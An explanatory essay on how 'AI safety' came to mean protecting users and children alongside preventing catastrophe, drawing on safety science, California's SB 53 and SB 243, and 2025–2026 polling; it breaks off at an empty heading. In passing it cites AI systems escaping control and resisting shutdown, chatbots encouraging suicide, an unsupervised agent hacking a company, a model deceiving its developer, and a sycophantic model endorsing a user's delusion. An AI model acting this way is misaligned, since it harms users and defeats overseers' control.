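# How "AI safety" came to mean protecting users and children

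## What people mean by AI safety

"AI safety" refers to a field of research, and more loosely to a set of policies, aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. In American public life the phrase has two main senses. In the catastrophic-risk sense, it means preventing mass harm from very capable AI. Standard examples are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and a system that escapes its operators' control and resists shutdown. In the user-protection sense, it means preventing harm to the people who use a product, above all children and vulnerable adults. Typical examples are a chatbot that encourages a depressed user to hurt herself and a companion app that draws a thirteen-year-old into sexual talk.

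Some speakers contrast the two senses. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) says that the most pressing AI risks "are not hypothetical", and that the safety of end users is paramount because of allegations that chatbots encouraged self-harm and the mass production of sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. But the child in a fabricated image need not be a user, so "the safety of end users" doesn't fully cover this harm. Stamos, in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course, divides AI safety into four categories: an artificial general intelligence with the wrong goals, accidents such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, misuse such as deepfake fraud, and slow social effects such as mass job loss. In his scheme, child abuse images fall under misuse, while a chatbot that harms its own user would presumably count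 as an accident.

### Safety science and concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) measures newer uses of "safety" against the definition in safety science, the discipline behind safety engineering in nuclear power, aviation and cars. Under that definition, a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and since engineers can rarely remove it altogether, somebody has to judge how much is acceptable for a given machine in a given setting. Harm covers damage to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health has traditionally included death, fractures, burns and severe psychological injury such as trauma. Fearnley and Habli chose this definition because AI safety researchers borrow many of their methods from safety science, industrial standards such as IEC 61508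 (for electronic safety systems) use much the same one, and people in the discipline broadly agree on what safety means.

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. A concept creeps vertically when it expands to include milder cases, and horizontally when it expands to include new kinds of cases. The concept of bullying, which has expanded in both ways, meant intentional, repeated aggression among children against someone with less power in the 1970s. It later expanded vertically to include single acts, unintended acts and acts against equals, and horizontally to include aggression among adults at work, shunning and online abuse.

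Fearnley and Habli find that the meaning of safety in AI has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or the erosion of democratic institutions, and existential risk, the danger that a highly advanced system causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse. It has also expanded vertically to include mental and emotional wellbeing, with concerns such as distress, over-reliance on a chatbot and compulsive use. They cite researchers who want mental-health tests among the safety benchmarks for language models, and Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause psychological harm. They attribute the expansion partly to the technology, since a chatbot adapts to each user and reaches many people, and partly to concern for particular groups, since an exchange that is mild for most people may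 be serious for a child or someone who is already ill.

On this account, existential risk is itself a late addition to the meaning of safety, so neither camp can claim the original meaning. Researchers who complain that child protection has taken over the word are defending a meaning that, by the engineers' standard, catastrophic-risk research had already stretched. User-protection advocates have also stretched it, because loneliness and low mood fell below the old threshold. Suicide met that threshold, since death is the plainest harm on the safety-science list, although a conversation is a new route to it.

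Fearnley and Habli support this finding with quotations from papers, institutes and laws, but they do not count how often the word was used in each sense. Their baseline also comes from a neighbouring discipline rather than from the history of the phrase "AI safety". They partly acknowledge this when they write that they track a change of context as well as a change over time. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, hold that the habit of defining the field by catastrophe is as old as the phrase itself. Both findings can be true, because the first is about the word "safety" and the second is about the phrase "AI safety".

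Fearnley and Habli don't judge whether the creep is progress or decline, but they do describe its effects. A wider concept leads developers to consider a system's effects on people and institutions as well as its data and architecture. It also improves safety cases, the structured arguments, first used in the British nuclear industry, by which an operator shows that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. Because "harm" could mean many things, the operator has to say which harms the argument covers and to whom. The drawbacks they name are disputes within the field, an overloaded discipline and a word that may end up meaning very little. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who said after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

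### The 2024 dispute over the term

The dispute over the term reached the press in March 2024, before it centered on chatbots and teenagers. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, described a panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI, where members discussed what the term should cover. The disputed additions at the time were algorithmic bias and the ethnic diversity of generated images. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' software lend fairly, which he saw as different problems. He also guessed that people who work on bias were broadening the term to end work on preventing extinction, but he offered no evidence of this.

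Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on existential risk, advised, "It's better to just be more precise about the concerns that you have." Someone worried about deepfakes or openly released models would name that concern instead of saying "AI safety". This would clear up most of the confusion, but campaigners would lose a vague term that can hold together allies who understand it differently.

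Albergotti asked readers to imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also handling discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He argued that nobody has the capacity for all of that, and that a single label would expose uncontroversial work, such as keeping bioweapon recipes out of models, to the fights over content moderation.

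Alondra Nelson, who had led the drafting of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that he had the history backwards. She said that academic researchers, and then companies' trust and safety teams, had used a broad definition from the start, and that the British government narrowed it in 2023 when it set up an institute for the technical risks of advanced models. She pointed out that the American vice president, speaking on the same weekend, had listed young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers as AI safety issues. The user-protection sense therefore had official standing in the United States nearly two years before the chatbot legislation of late 2025.

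The evidence supports Nelson on the published definitions of AI safety, and Albergotti on who used the phrase and for what. Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from philosophy between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept, which governs how they apply the word in practice. The influential technical agenda of 2016 by Dario Amodei and others defined the problem broadly, as unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed real-world systems. Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that researchers went on treating bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

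*Alignment and safety part one*, a post on the LessWrong forum by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and describes it as an attempt to make work on extinction respectable by grouping it with things like self-driving cars that do not crash. The grouping worked well enough that people working on extinction needed a new phrase, "AI existential safety", for their original concern. By the time of the post, "AI safety" had again become shorthand for that concern, though it kept its wider uses. This is one participant's view of other people's motives, but if it is right, the people who first deliberately widened the term are the ones who now most often object to its breadth.

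Albergotti had also reported a worry that conservatives would come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI", and something close to that happened. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit, and that the United States then removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. Kraus writes that some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. He also blames industry lobbying and competition with China, so the wide definition was at most one cause. "Security" had an agreed meaning, protecting models from hacking and theft, but the experts who spoke to Axios for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* could not agree on what "safety" meant.

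### Three claims that "redefinition" can make

The claim that AI safety has been redefined as child protection can mean any of three things, some of which require much more proof than others.

- Widening: people now apply the phrase to more kinds of harm than they used to. Dated definitions, guidelines or laws that treat a new harm as a matter of AI safety are enough to establish this.
- A moved default: when a speaker says "AI safety" without further explanation, listeners now think first of something else. This calls for proportions over time, within one kind of speaker or audience.
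- Replacement: the old meaning has gone, or has become so rare that people who use it are misunderstood. This calls for evidence of absence.

The meaning of "safety" has almost indisputably widened if we start from how engineers used the word, and the examples in Fearnley and Habli are the right kind of evidence for this. Nelson's objection applies only to the claim that "AI safety" started with a narrow meaning and that youth mental health was a later addition.

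A change in the default meaning of "AI safety" is harder to show. A good test would sort a sample of newspaper articles or bills from several years by the sense in which each uses the phrase, then compare shares, because raw counts of child-safety stories can rise while the share of catastrophe stories rises too. Another would ask people, more than once, to say in their own words what "AI safety" means. A poll question that already explains the phrase shows how the pollster uses it but little about how respondents do. Any result would hold only for the group studied. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) traces how "alignment" suggests moral harmony to the public while engineers use it for narrow training targets, and "AI safety" could likewise have one default meaning among state legislators and another among researchers. A University of Nottingham blog post written in response to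 the Semafor dispute offers a rough starting point. It counted many separate "AI safeties", in trains, medicine and finance, but found that the experts getting public attention were those who linked the phrase to existential risk.

One reason to expect the default meaning of "AI safety" to shift is that some harms are easier to see than others. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique from the same month as Albergotti's piece, argues that the term is attractive because nobody could be against it, and that it favours visible harms. People may not notice a structural disadvantage until the person who suffers it complains. A teenager's death with a saved chat log is much more visible than a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

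A few counterexamples show that the newer sense of "AI safety", protecting users and children, has not replaced the older one, preventing catastrophe. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* applies the phrase to a statute about catastrophic risk. In September 2026 the journalist Judd Legum used it for executives' warnings that their own models are dangerous (*Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026)). A few days later Émile Torres, a critic of the field, declared that "AI safety" and existential risk had "officially gone mainstream" (*AI Safety, Explained* (2026)). Neither writer is sympathetic to the catastrophic-risk camp, so their usage is some evidence that the older sense is common well beyond it. Aguirre guessed in 2024 that coverage of "safety" was near its peak and that other words would soon take over, but that has not happened either.

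### Terms from the law

Legislators cannot leave their words as loose as speakers do, and a few legal terms matter for everything that follows.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems, so the models it covers change over time. Because a statute needs a test that an engineer can check before training begins, California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets a threshold based on computing power. It counts as a frontier model any broadly trained general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations (full text in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025)). The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each year from 2027,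 a state department must recommend whether to update these definitions.

California's Senate Bill 243, signed two weeks after SB 53, regulates companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. It covers any system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, video-game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm, and simple voice assistants. SB 53 applies to systems based on the scale of their training and SB 243 based on what they do for a person, so one model can fall under both.

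A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Someone harmed by a breach can sue without pointing to a specific rule, which is why companies resist such duties and advocates seek them. SB 53 comes close to the idea in its preamble, where the legislature finds that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Its binding sections instead require developers to publish safety frameworks, comply with them and report serious incidents.

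Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, as the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) distinguish two forms in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress. Express preemption happens when a federal statute states that it displaces state law. Implied preemption happens when federal rules cover a field so thoroughly that they leave no room for state rules, as in nuclear safety, or when state law makes federal law impossible to follow or obstructs its purpose. Congress can protect a category of state law with a savings clause, usually called a carve-out in political argument. Congress has to draft these clauses carefully because courts can find implied preemption even when a preemption clause doesn't cover the state law.

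### Four test cases

When "AI safety" means protecting users, the central case is a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide. According to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, plaintiffs have alleged in lawsuits that chatbots facilitated suicide and fostered dependency. SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content before their companion chatbots can talk to anyone, and it adds reminders and limits on sexual material for users the operator knows to be minors. SB 53 does not cover such a case because its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

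Harms can also be sorted by cause rather than size. A contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The story of AI might be this* argues that if developers cannot reliably stop a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old to kill himself, they have little hope of controlling a system more capable than any human. On that view, the death belongs to both senses of "AI safety". The inference is open to doubt, because the fault behind one death may be a neglected filter that a company could fix in a week, while the fear about superhuman systems concerns faults that nobody knows how to fix. The case shows that current controls fail, but not whether they fail for reasons that would also make superhuman systems hard to control.

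Whether a model that helps with a bioweapon is an AI safety problem depends on the definition. It seems to be the easiest case for the catastrophic-risk sense, and SB 53 lists expert-level help with such weapons first among its triggers, except where the same information was already public. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to "unintended" harm in non-adversarial settings, which makes a terrorist's deliberate misuse a borderline case at best. Stamos classifies harms by who causes them, so a bioweapon made by a human using AI as a tool falls in the same category as deepfake fraud. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* objects on practical grounds that AI amplifies a danger that exists anyway, so calling it an AI safety problem encourages people to look for the answer inside the model when much of the neglected work is in pandemic preparedness.

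If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, breaks into a company, the victim is not a user, so the user-protection sense of "AI safety" does not apply. Whether the catastrophic-risk sense applies depends on who directed the agent and how much damage followed. If a criminal gave the order, this is ordinary hacking with a new tool, and security people will treat it as their field. If the agent acted without meaningful human oversight, the break-in matches SB 53's description of an unsupervised cyberattack, but a theft that costs a few million dollars is far below the law's threshold. It might not even count as a reportable "critical safety incident", which requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. People who worry about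 loss of control would still take the break-in seriously as a warning. Safety science is also concerned with property damage, so it offers a third way to classify the break-in, though neither camp uses it much.

The last case is a model that flatters a delusional adult by agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him. Fearnley and Habli list a chatbot worsening a mental health condition as an example of vertical creep. The case belongs to the user-protection sense of AI safety, but it also resembles, on a small scale, the oldest theoretical worry on the other side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, justified safety research by the danger that a system's assigned objectives will not capture what people want. A model that endorses a delusion because its training rewarded pleasing answers fits that description. California law gives this man little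 protection. He is not a minor, and the self-harm referral applies only if he speaks of suicide. The chatbot must disclose that it is not human only where a reasonable person would be misled, a test that leaves out the people most likely to be taken in.

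## What polls show about the public's priorities

Opinion polls should show whether the American public now means something different by "AI safety", or wants something different from it. Pollsters asked about AI often in 2025 and 2026, but their results seem contradictory because some surveys find large majorities alarmed and others find almost nobody interested. Much of the contradiction disappears once we separate four things a poll can measure.

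In an agreement question, people say whether they accept a single statement or proposal. In a forced choice, they pick between two options. In a ranking, they choose the most important items from a list, which measures salience, meaning how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. In a vote-influence question, they say whether an issue affected or will affect their vote.

People can believe AI is dangerous without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents expected extinction and did not name AI, so only about 2% both expected extinction and named AI. That is roughly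 7% of those who expected extinction, close to the 6% among all voters. Rounding makes the estimate rough, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had little to do with treating it as a priority. The "don't care" in the title overstates the result, because someone who ranked AI third, behind prices and health care, would not be counted in the 6%.

### Agreement with a statement

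Two surveys by institutions that don't campaign for AI laws provide a baseline. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. In it, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports interviews with 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20. Of these, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much.

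Agreement is higher in polls by advocacy groups. The AI Policy Institute says its purpose is to educate policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it asked 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, whether they agreed or disagreed with three statements about control. Of these voters, 84% agreed that Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control of AI is addressed, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled.

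These figures show that almost nobody objects to controlling AI, but not that 84% of voters worry about losing control of it. Someone who had never heard of the idea could reasonably agree that Congress should deal with the risk if there is one. People also tend to agree with statements like this when they have no competing option and no drawbacks to consider.

The percentages are even higher when pollsters ask about children. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,022 voters with the polling firm Echelon Insights and found 93% concerned about children's exposure to highly sexualized AI-generated content, according to its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025). The same pollsters found 85% concerned about the effect of chatbots and AI companions on children and teenagers, according to *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming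 Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that works on marriage and family policy, found with YouGov that 90% of Americans wanted families to be able to sue AI companies whose products contribute to harms such as suicide, addiction or sexual exploitation. Inside Telecom, a trade publication, reported that result in *Americans Overwhelmingly Demand AI Safeguards, Survey Shows*.

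The 85% and 84% figures don't show that voters worry equally about chatbots and about loss of control, because one measures concern and the other measures approval of action by Congress. Even if the questions matched, percentages this high would make it hard to tell mild preferences from strong ones.

*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. On American job creation, 56% thought it hurt and 21% thought it helped. Neither privacy nor jobs is central to the child-protection camp or to the people worried about catastrophe.

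### Forced choices and their alternatives

A forced-choice question is more demanding because respondents must give up one good to choose another, but the results depend heavily on the alternative the pollster offers. Two polls from 2026 are useful here, along with those by the Institute for Family Studies, Common Sense Media and the AI Policy Institute. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara 2026) describes a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker 2026) presents a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a center-left think tank, and the polling firm GBAO.

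| Poll | Option most people chose | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, 2025, in Inside Telecom | Protecting children from harm by chatbots | Stopping states from overregulating AI | 90% chose child protection |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | An approach focused on protecting kids and teens from dangers online | An approach that generally avoids regulation, for the sake of growth and innovation | 86% to 7% |
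| Fox News, May 2026, in Balara | Protecting the public interest | Promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models | No regulation, with all responsibility on users | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same standards | A ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
| Third Way, July 2026, in Whittaker | Parents primarily responsible for keeping their children safe online | Government sets basic child safety standards | 52% to 37% |

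Voters preferred protection to deregulation by a wide margin, whether the pollster asked about children, the public interest or extreme risks. The AI Policy Institute described the extreme risks as AI creating bioweapons or evading human control, and 78% chose protection, only two points below Fox's result for the vague "public interest". The 90% and 86% for children therefore mostly show how few people want AI left unregulated. None of these pollsters asked voters to choose between protecting children and preventing a catastrophe, so the polls don't show which matters more to them.

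The wording of the two 2025 polls also limits what they show. Common Sense Media asked about "dangers online", which would include social media, pornography and strangers as well as chatbots. The Institute for Family Studies did name chatbots, but Inside Telecom paraphrases its question rather confusingly, so the exact balance between the two options is uncertain.

The last row of the table also concerns child safety, but respondents were choosing between government and parents, and only 37% gave government the main role. In the same survey, 83% supported safety standards for chatbots used by children. These results are consistent because a person can want rules and still think parents come first. Mothers split 48% for government and 44% for parents, while 60% of fathers chose parents. Only 7% of voters trusted technology companies to set their own child-safety policies. Support for government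 protection of children is therefore broad when the alternative is an unregulated industry, but much weaker when people can choose parents instead.

Mentioning children also seems to change answers about federal preemption. In May 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a Common Sense Media poll found that 59% of respondents opposed including the ban in the budget bill. When the statement mentioned the possible loss of protections for kids and teens, 70% said Congress should not stop states from regulating. A friendlier statement, that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", won 81% agreement. The corresponding figures among Republicans were 50%, 68% and 78%.

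The Institute for Family Studies got a similar spread from two separate polls. In November 2025, it and YouGov asked about adding preemption to a defense spending bill, without offering child protection as the alternative. According to Public Citizen, 57% were opposed and 19% in favor. Trump voters opposed it by only 43% to 25%, whereas 89% of them had chosen child protection in the other poll's chatbot question. The polls differed in other ways, and many people presumably have no view about what belongs in a defense bill. Still, a legislator could conclude from the institute's polls either that Trump voters were nearly unanimous or that many of them were undecided.

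The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they would ban a local data center, keeping the wording of the ban the same and changing only the alternative. When the alternative was a data center under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when it was one with mandatory safeguards. The institute concludes that voters object to data centers without rules, which may be right. The 19-point drop also shows that a sponsor can change a result substantially by changing the alternative, even if the question contains no arguments.

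Sponsors can shape a poll's message without falsifying its numbers, through the subjects they choose, the alternatives they offer and the headlines they write afterwards. Common Sense Media published its poll in the same month that it led 77 organizations in asking congressional leaders to drop the ban on state laws. Public Citizen writes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but its case against AI cites an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute in which only 17% said that expert-level AI should never be developed. Another 40% wanted a halt until it was proven controllable and safe. Pollsters with less of a stake in the issue find majorities in the same direction, but smaller ones. Annenberg's 65% who think the government has done too little is probably a better measure of the demand for new rules than the 78% who prefer standards to nothing.

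### Strong support and total support

The Third Way survey comes closest to comparing the two senses of AI safety, because the same voters responded to a similarly worded proposal from each and reported how strongly they felt. Among these voters, 83% supported safety standards for chatbots used by children, including 70% who did so strongly. For the most powerful AI models, 84% supported safety standards, including 58% who did so strongly.

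The proposals are effectively tied in total support, since the one-point difference is within the usual margin of sampling error of about three points either way for a sample of 1,000. The children's standards had twelve points more strong support, a gap much too large to be due to chance. Subtracting strong from total support leaves 13% who somewhat supported the children's standards and 26% who somewhat supported the standards for powerful models. About five in six supporters of the children's standards felt strongly about them, compared with about seven in ten supporters of the standards for powerful models.

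The ranking of the two proposals therefore depends on whether we count strong or total support, and Whittaker uses both. Whittaker ranks the children's standards second among all the policies tested in one passage, based on strong support, and third in another, based on total support, just behind the standards for powerful models. Protecting victims of scams, deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content ranked first by both measures, with 74% strong and 89% total support.

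Total support is the better figure for a legislator who wants to know whether a vote for frontier rules would anger people, and it is reassuring. Strong support matters more to a campaign that needs volunteers, donors or phone calls to a senator, and protections for children have a clear lead on that measure. But respondents give up nothing by saying "strongly". Their answers don't show whether they would change their vote over chatbot rules, and don't measure salience, because a voter can feel strongly about twenty proposals in a row.

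The gap does not prove that voters care less about catastrophe. The children's proposal mentions a victim, while "the most powerful AI models" mentions neither a victim nor a harm. Some of the 26% may have liked the idea of standards without knowing what they would prevent. The AI Policy Institute did mention bioweapons and loss of control, and it got a large majority, but its published summary gives choices between policies rather than degrees of support. The two surveys therefore don't show whether describing the danger would close the gap. A pollster could test this by describing both harms equally concretely and recording the same four degrees of support and opposition.

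### Rankings of worries

Third Way also asked voters to rate a long list of concerns, including AI. Children and teenagers becoming victims of online predators ranked highest, above the rising cost of living. Elderly people falling for sophisticated online scams ranked just below the cost of living. The pace of AI development was in the bottom half, and China overtaking the United States as the dominant economic power came last.

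Whittaker reads this as voters caring more about immediate harms than abstract ones. The ranking fits that reading, but it is weaker evidence about AI safety than it seems. Online predators are people, and parents feared them long before chatbots existed. The items at the other end of the ranking, the pace of AI development and economic competition with China, are blandly worded and don't describe a catastrophe.

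Fraud ranks high when the list contains only AI harms. JL Partners surveyed more than 3,000 people between December 2025 and February 2026 and asked for their top three concerns. Falling for AI-powered fraud came first, chosen by 37%, while 18% chose political bias in AI. These figures come from *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), a blog's repost of a news story, so they deserve less weight than the other polling figures. They are, however, consistent with Third Way's finding that protection from scams was the most popular policy.

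The issue voters rank first can depend on which issues a poll lists. MacKenzie's *Voters Concerned About AI National Security Risks* describes a Morning Consult poll of over 2,000 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates AI regulation. Asked which AI issues they wanted the administration to address, voters put national security at the top, and 76% thought that foreign actors were likely to use AI to harm the United States. Foreign attack and Chinese economic dominance are different worries, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But a campaigner could cite one poll to say that voters rank foreign threats first and the other to say that they rank them last.

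The public ranks existential risk lowest among potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports the finding but doesn't give the question, the full list of concerns or the date. The finding probably comes from the study announced in the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. If so, it is not specifically about Americans.

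The Inquirer's ranking, which compares extinction with other AI harms, can be confused with another result from the same foundation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, cites Seismic for the claim that AI as a whole ranks low beside other public issues, such as inflation and health care.

Independent evidence supports the finding that AI as a whole ranks low. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people online in January 2026 and placed AI 29th out of 39 issues, although AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. The finding that existential risk ranks last among AI worries is plausible but has less support. It also suits Seismic's message, since the foundation stressed in its announcement that people expect AI to make their lives worse in personal ways. Even if existential risk does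 rank last, many people may still worry about it, as The Argument's 27% suggests.

An open question avoids suggesting answers, as a list does. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* takes its figure from the share who mentioned AI, robots or computers without a prompt. The estimate is imprecise because the survey had only 300 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It also measures whether people connect AI with extinction when asked about extinction, and people can make that connection without worrying about it.

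Some accounts of shrinking interest in catastrophe cite a reported fall in concern about loss of control, from 67% to 36%, which can't serve as evidence because neither number comes with a pollster, a date or a question. The two surveys would be comparable only if they used the same wording, kind of sample and format. A change of format alone could produce a drop of this size. Suppose 67% said they were concerned when asked about loss of control on its own, and 36% chose it when a later survey asked for their top three concerns from a list. That 36% would be rather high, because even fraud, the leading worry in the JL Partners survey, reached only 37% in that format.

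### The November 2026 election

Exit polls from the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 appeared to show that AI had become a voting issue. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as a sign that voters had given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

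The 56% is large, but voters could call as many issues important as they liked. In the same exit poll, 90% called government corruption important, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. In the AP's voter poll, about one in four voters called AI data centers crucial.

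Far fewer voters chose AI data centers when they had to name a single top issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that 3% called them the most important issue facing the country in an October NBC poll. The firm TrueDot.ai also got 3% when it asked 1,952 registered voters in late October what mattered most to their vote, which put data centers 14th out of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for that survey and had an interest in the result, but NBC's figure suggests that the payment didn't distort it.

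TrueDot also tested how wording affects this kind of question by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that entire half, 33% reported an influence. Sponsorship doesn't explain the 24-point difference, because the same firm asked both halves in the same week for the same client. The direct question assumes some influence and asks only how much, so many people report some.

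Questions about future votes have the same weakness. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters consider it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters could say this about almost any subject, and because the question combines regulation with job protection, someone who cares only about jobs would say yes.

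Reason's writer still thinks data centers mattered. He notes that 3% is much more than in 2024, when practically nobody would have named them, and that anger about electricity prices feeds into the cost-of-living concerns that voters ranked first. Both points are fair, and they support Lundry's conclusion that the issue was really the power bill. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI.

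Open-ended answers show similar priorities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on local data centers. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. The answers in this last group come closest to either sense of AI safety. One respondent wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which fits both.

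Distrust of AI may well have added to the opposition. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good opposed having a data center nearby, while those who think it will help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that data centers symbolize the fear of losing jobs to AI as well as rising energy prices. He may be right, but NBC's exit poll combined AI and data centers in one question, so it can't separate voters who fear superintelligence from those who dislike a noisy building or a high electricity bill. The question also didn't cover harm to children from chatbots.

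### "AI safety" in the questions themselves

None of these surveys shows that the public equates AI safety with protecting children, and none was designed to. Pollsters could test this by asking an open-ended question about the phrase, or by splitting the sample, as TrueDot did, and changing the phrase for one half.

When a poll question mentions "AI safety", respondents can supply their own meaning. In a September 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, according to Public Citizen, and 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. A mother worried about companion chatbots, a researcher worried about bioweapons and someone who only wanted their medical records kept private would all say yes. Third Way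 used "safety standards" for both children's chatbots and the most powerful models, which suggests that voters accept the word in either setting.

The narrower meanings of "AI safety" come from the polls' sponsors, each of which uses the phrase for its own cause. In its press release, Common Sense Media says that Congress was considering a ban on "state AI safety laws", and its case against the ban is mostly about kids and teens. The AI Policy Institute calls voters who want advanced AI under binding standards and human control the "AI Safety Majority". Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports, under a heading about "AI safety regulation", a poll from earlier that year of 2,830 likely voters in toss-up House districts and 3,969 in states with competitive Senate races. In each group, 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation. Both organizations found large majorities for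 regulation.

The polls are good evidence that voters of both parties feel very strongly about harm to children, and that campaigners can rely on this. But voters feel about as strongly about fraud and privacy. In the Third Way survey, 90% were concerned about how companies handle their personal data, and more voters strongly supported protection from scams and deepfakes than strongly supported standards for children's chatbots. If public worry alone decided what "AI safety" means, there would be at least as much reason for it to mean protection from fraud as protection of children.

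## Which dangers the news called AI safety

Most people encounter the phrase "AI safety" in the news, so reporters' usage is better evidence of its default meaning than a poll that never asks about the phrase. Researchers have counted how often the phrase appears and which AI risks journalists cover. No known count sorts news stories by the phrase's meaning, so that has to be inferred from examples.

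### Counts of AI coverage

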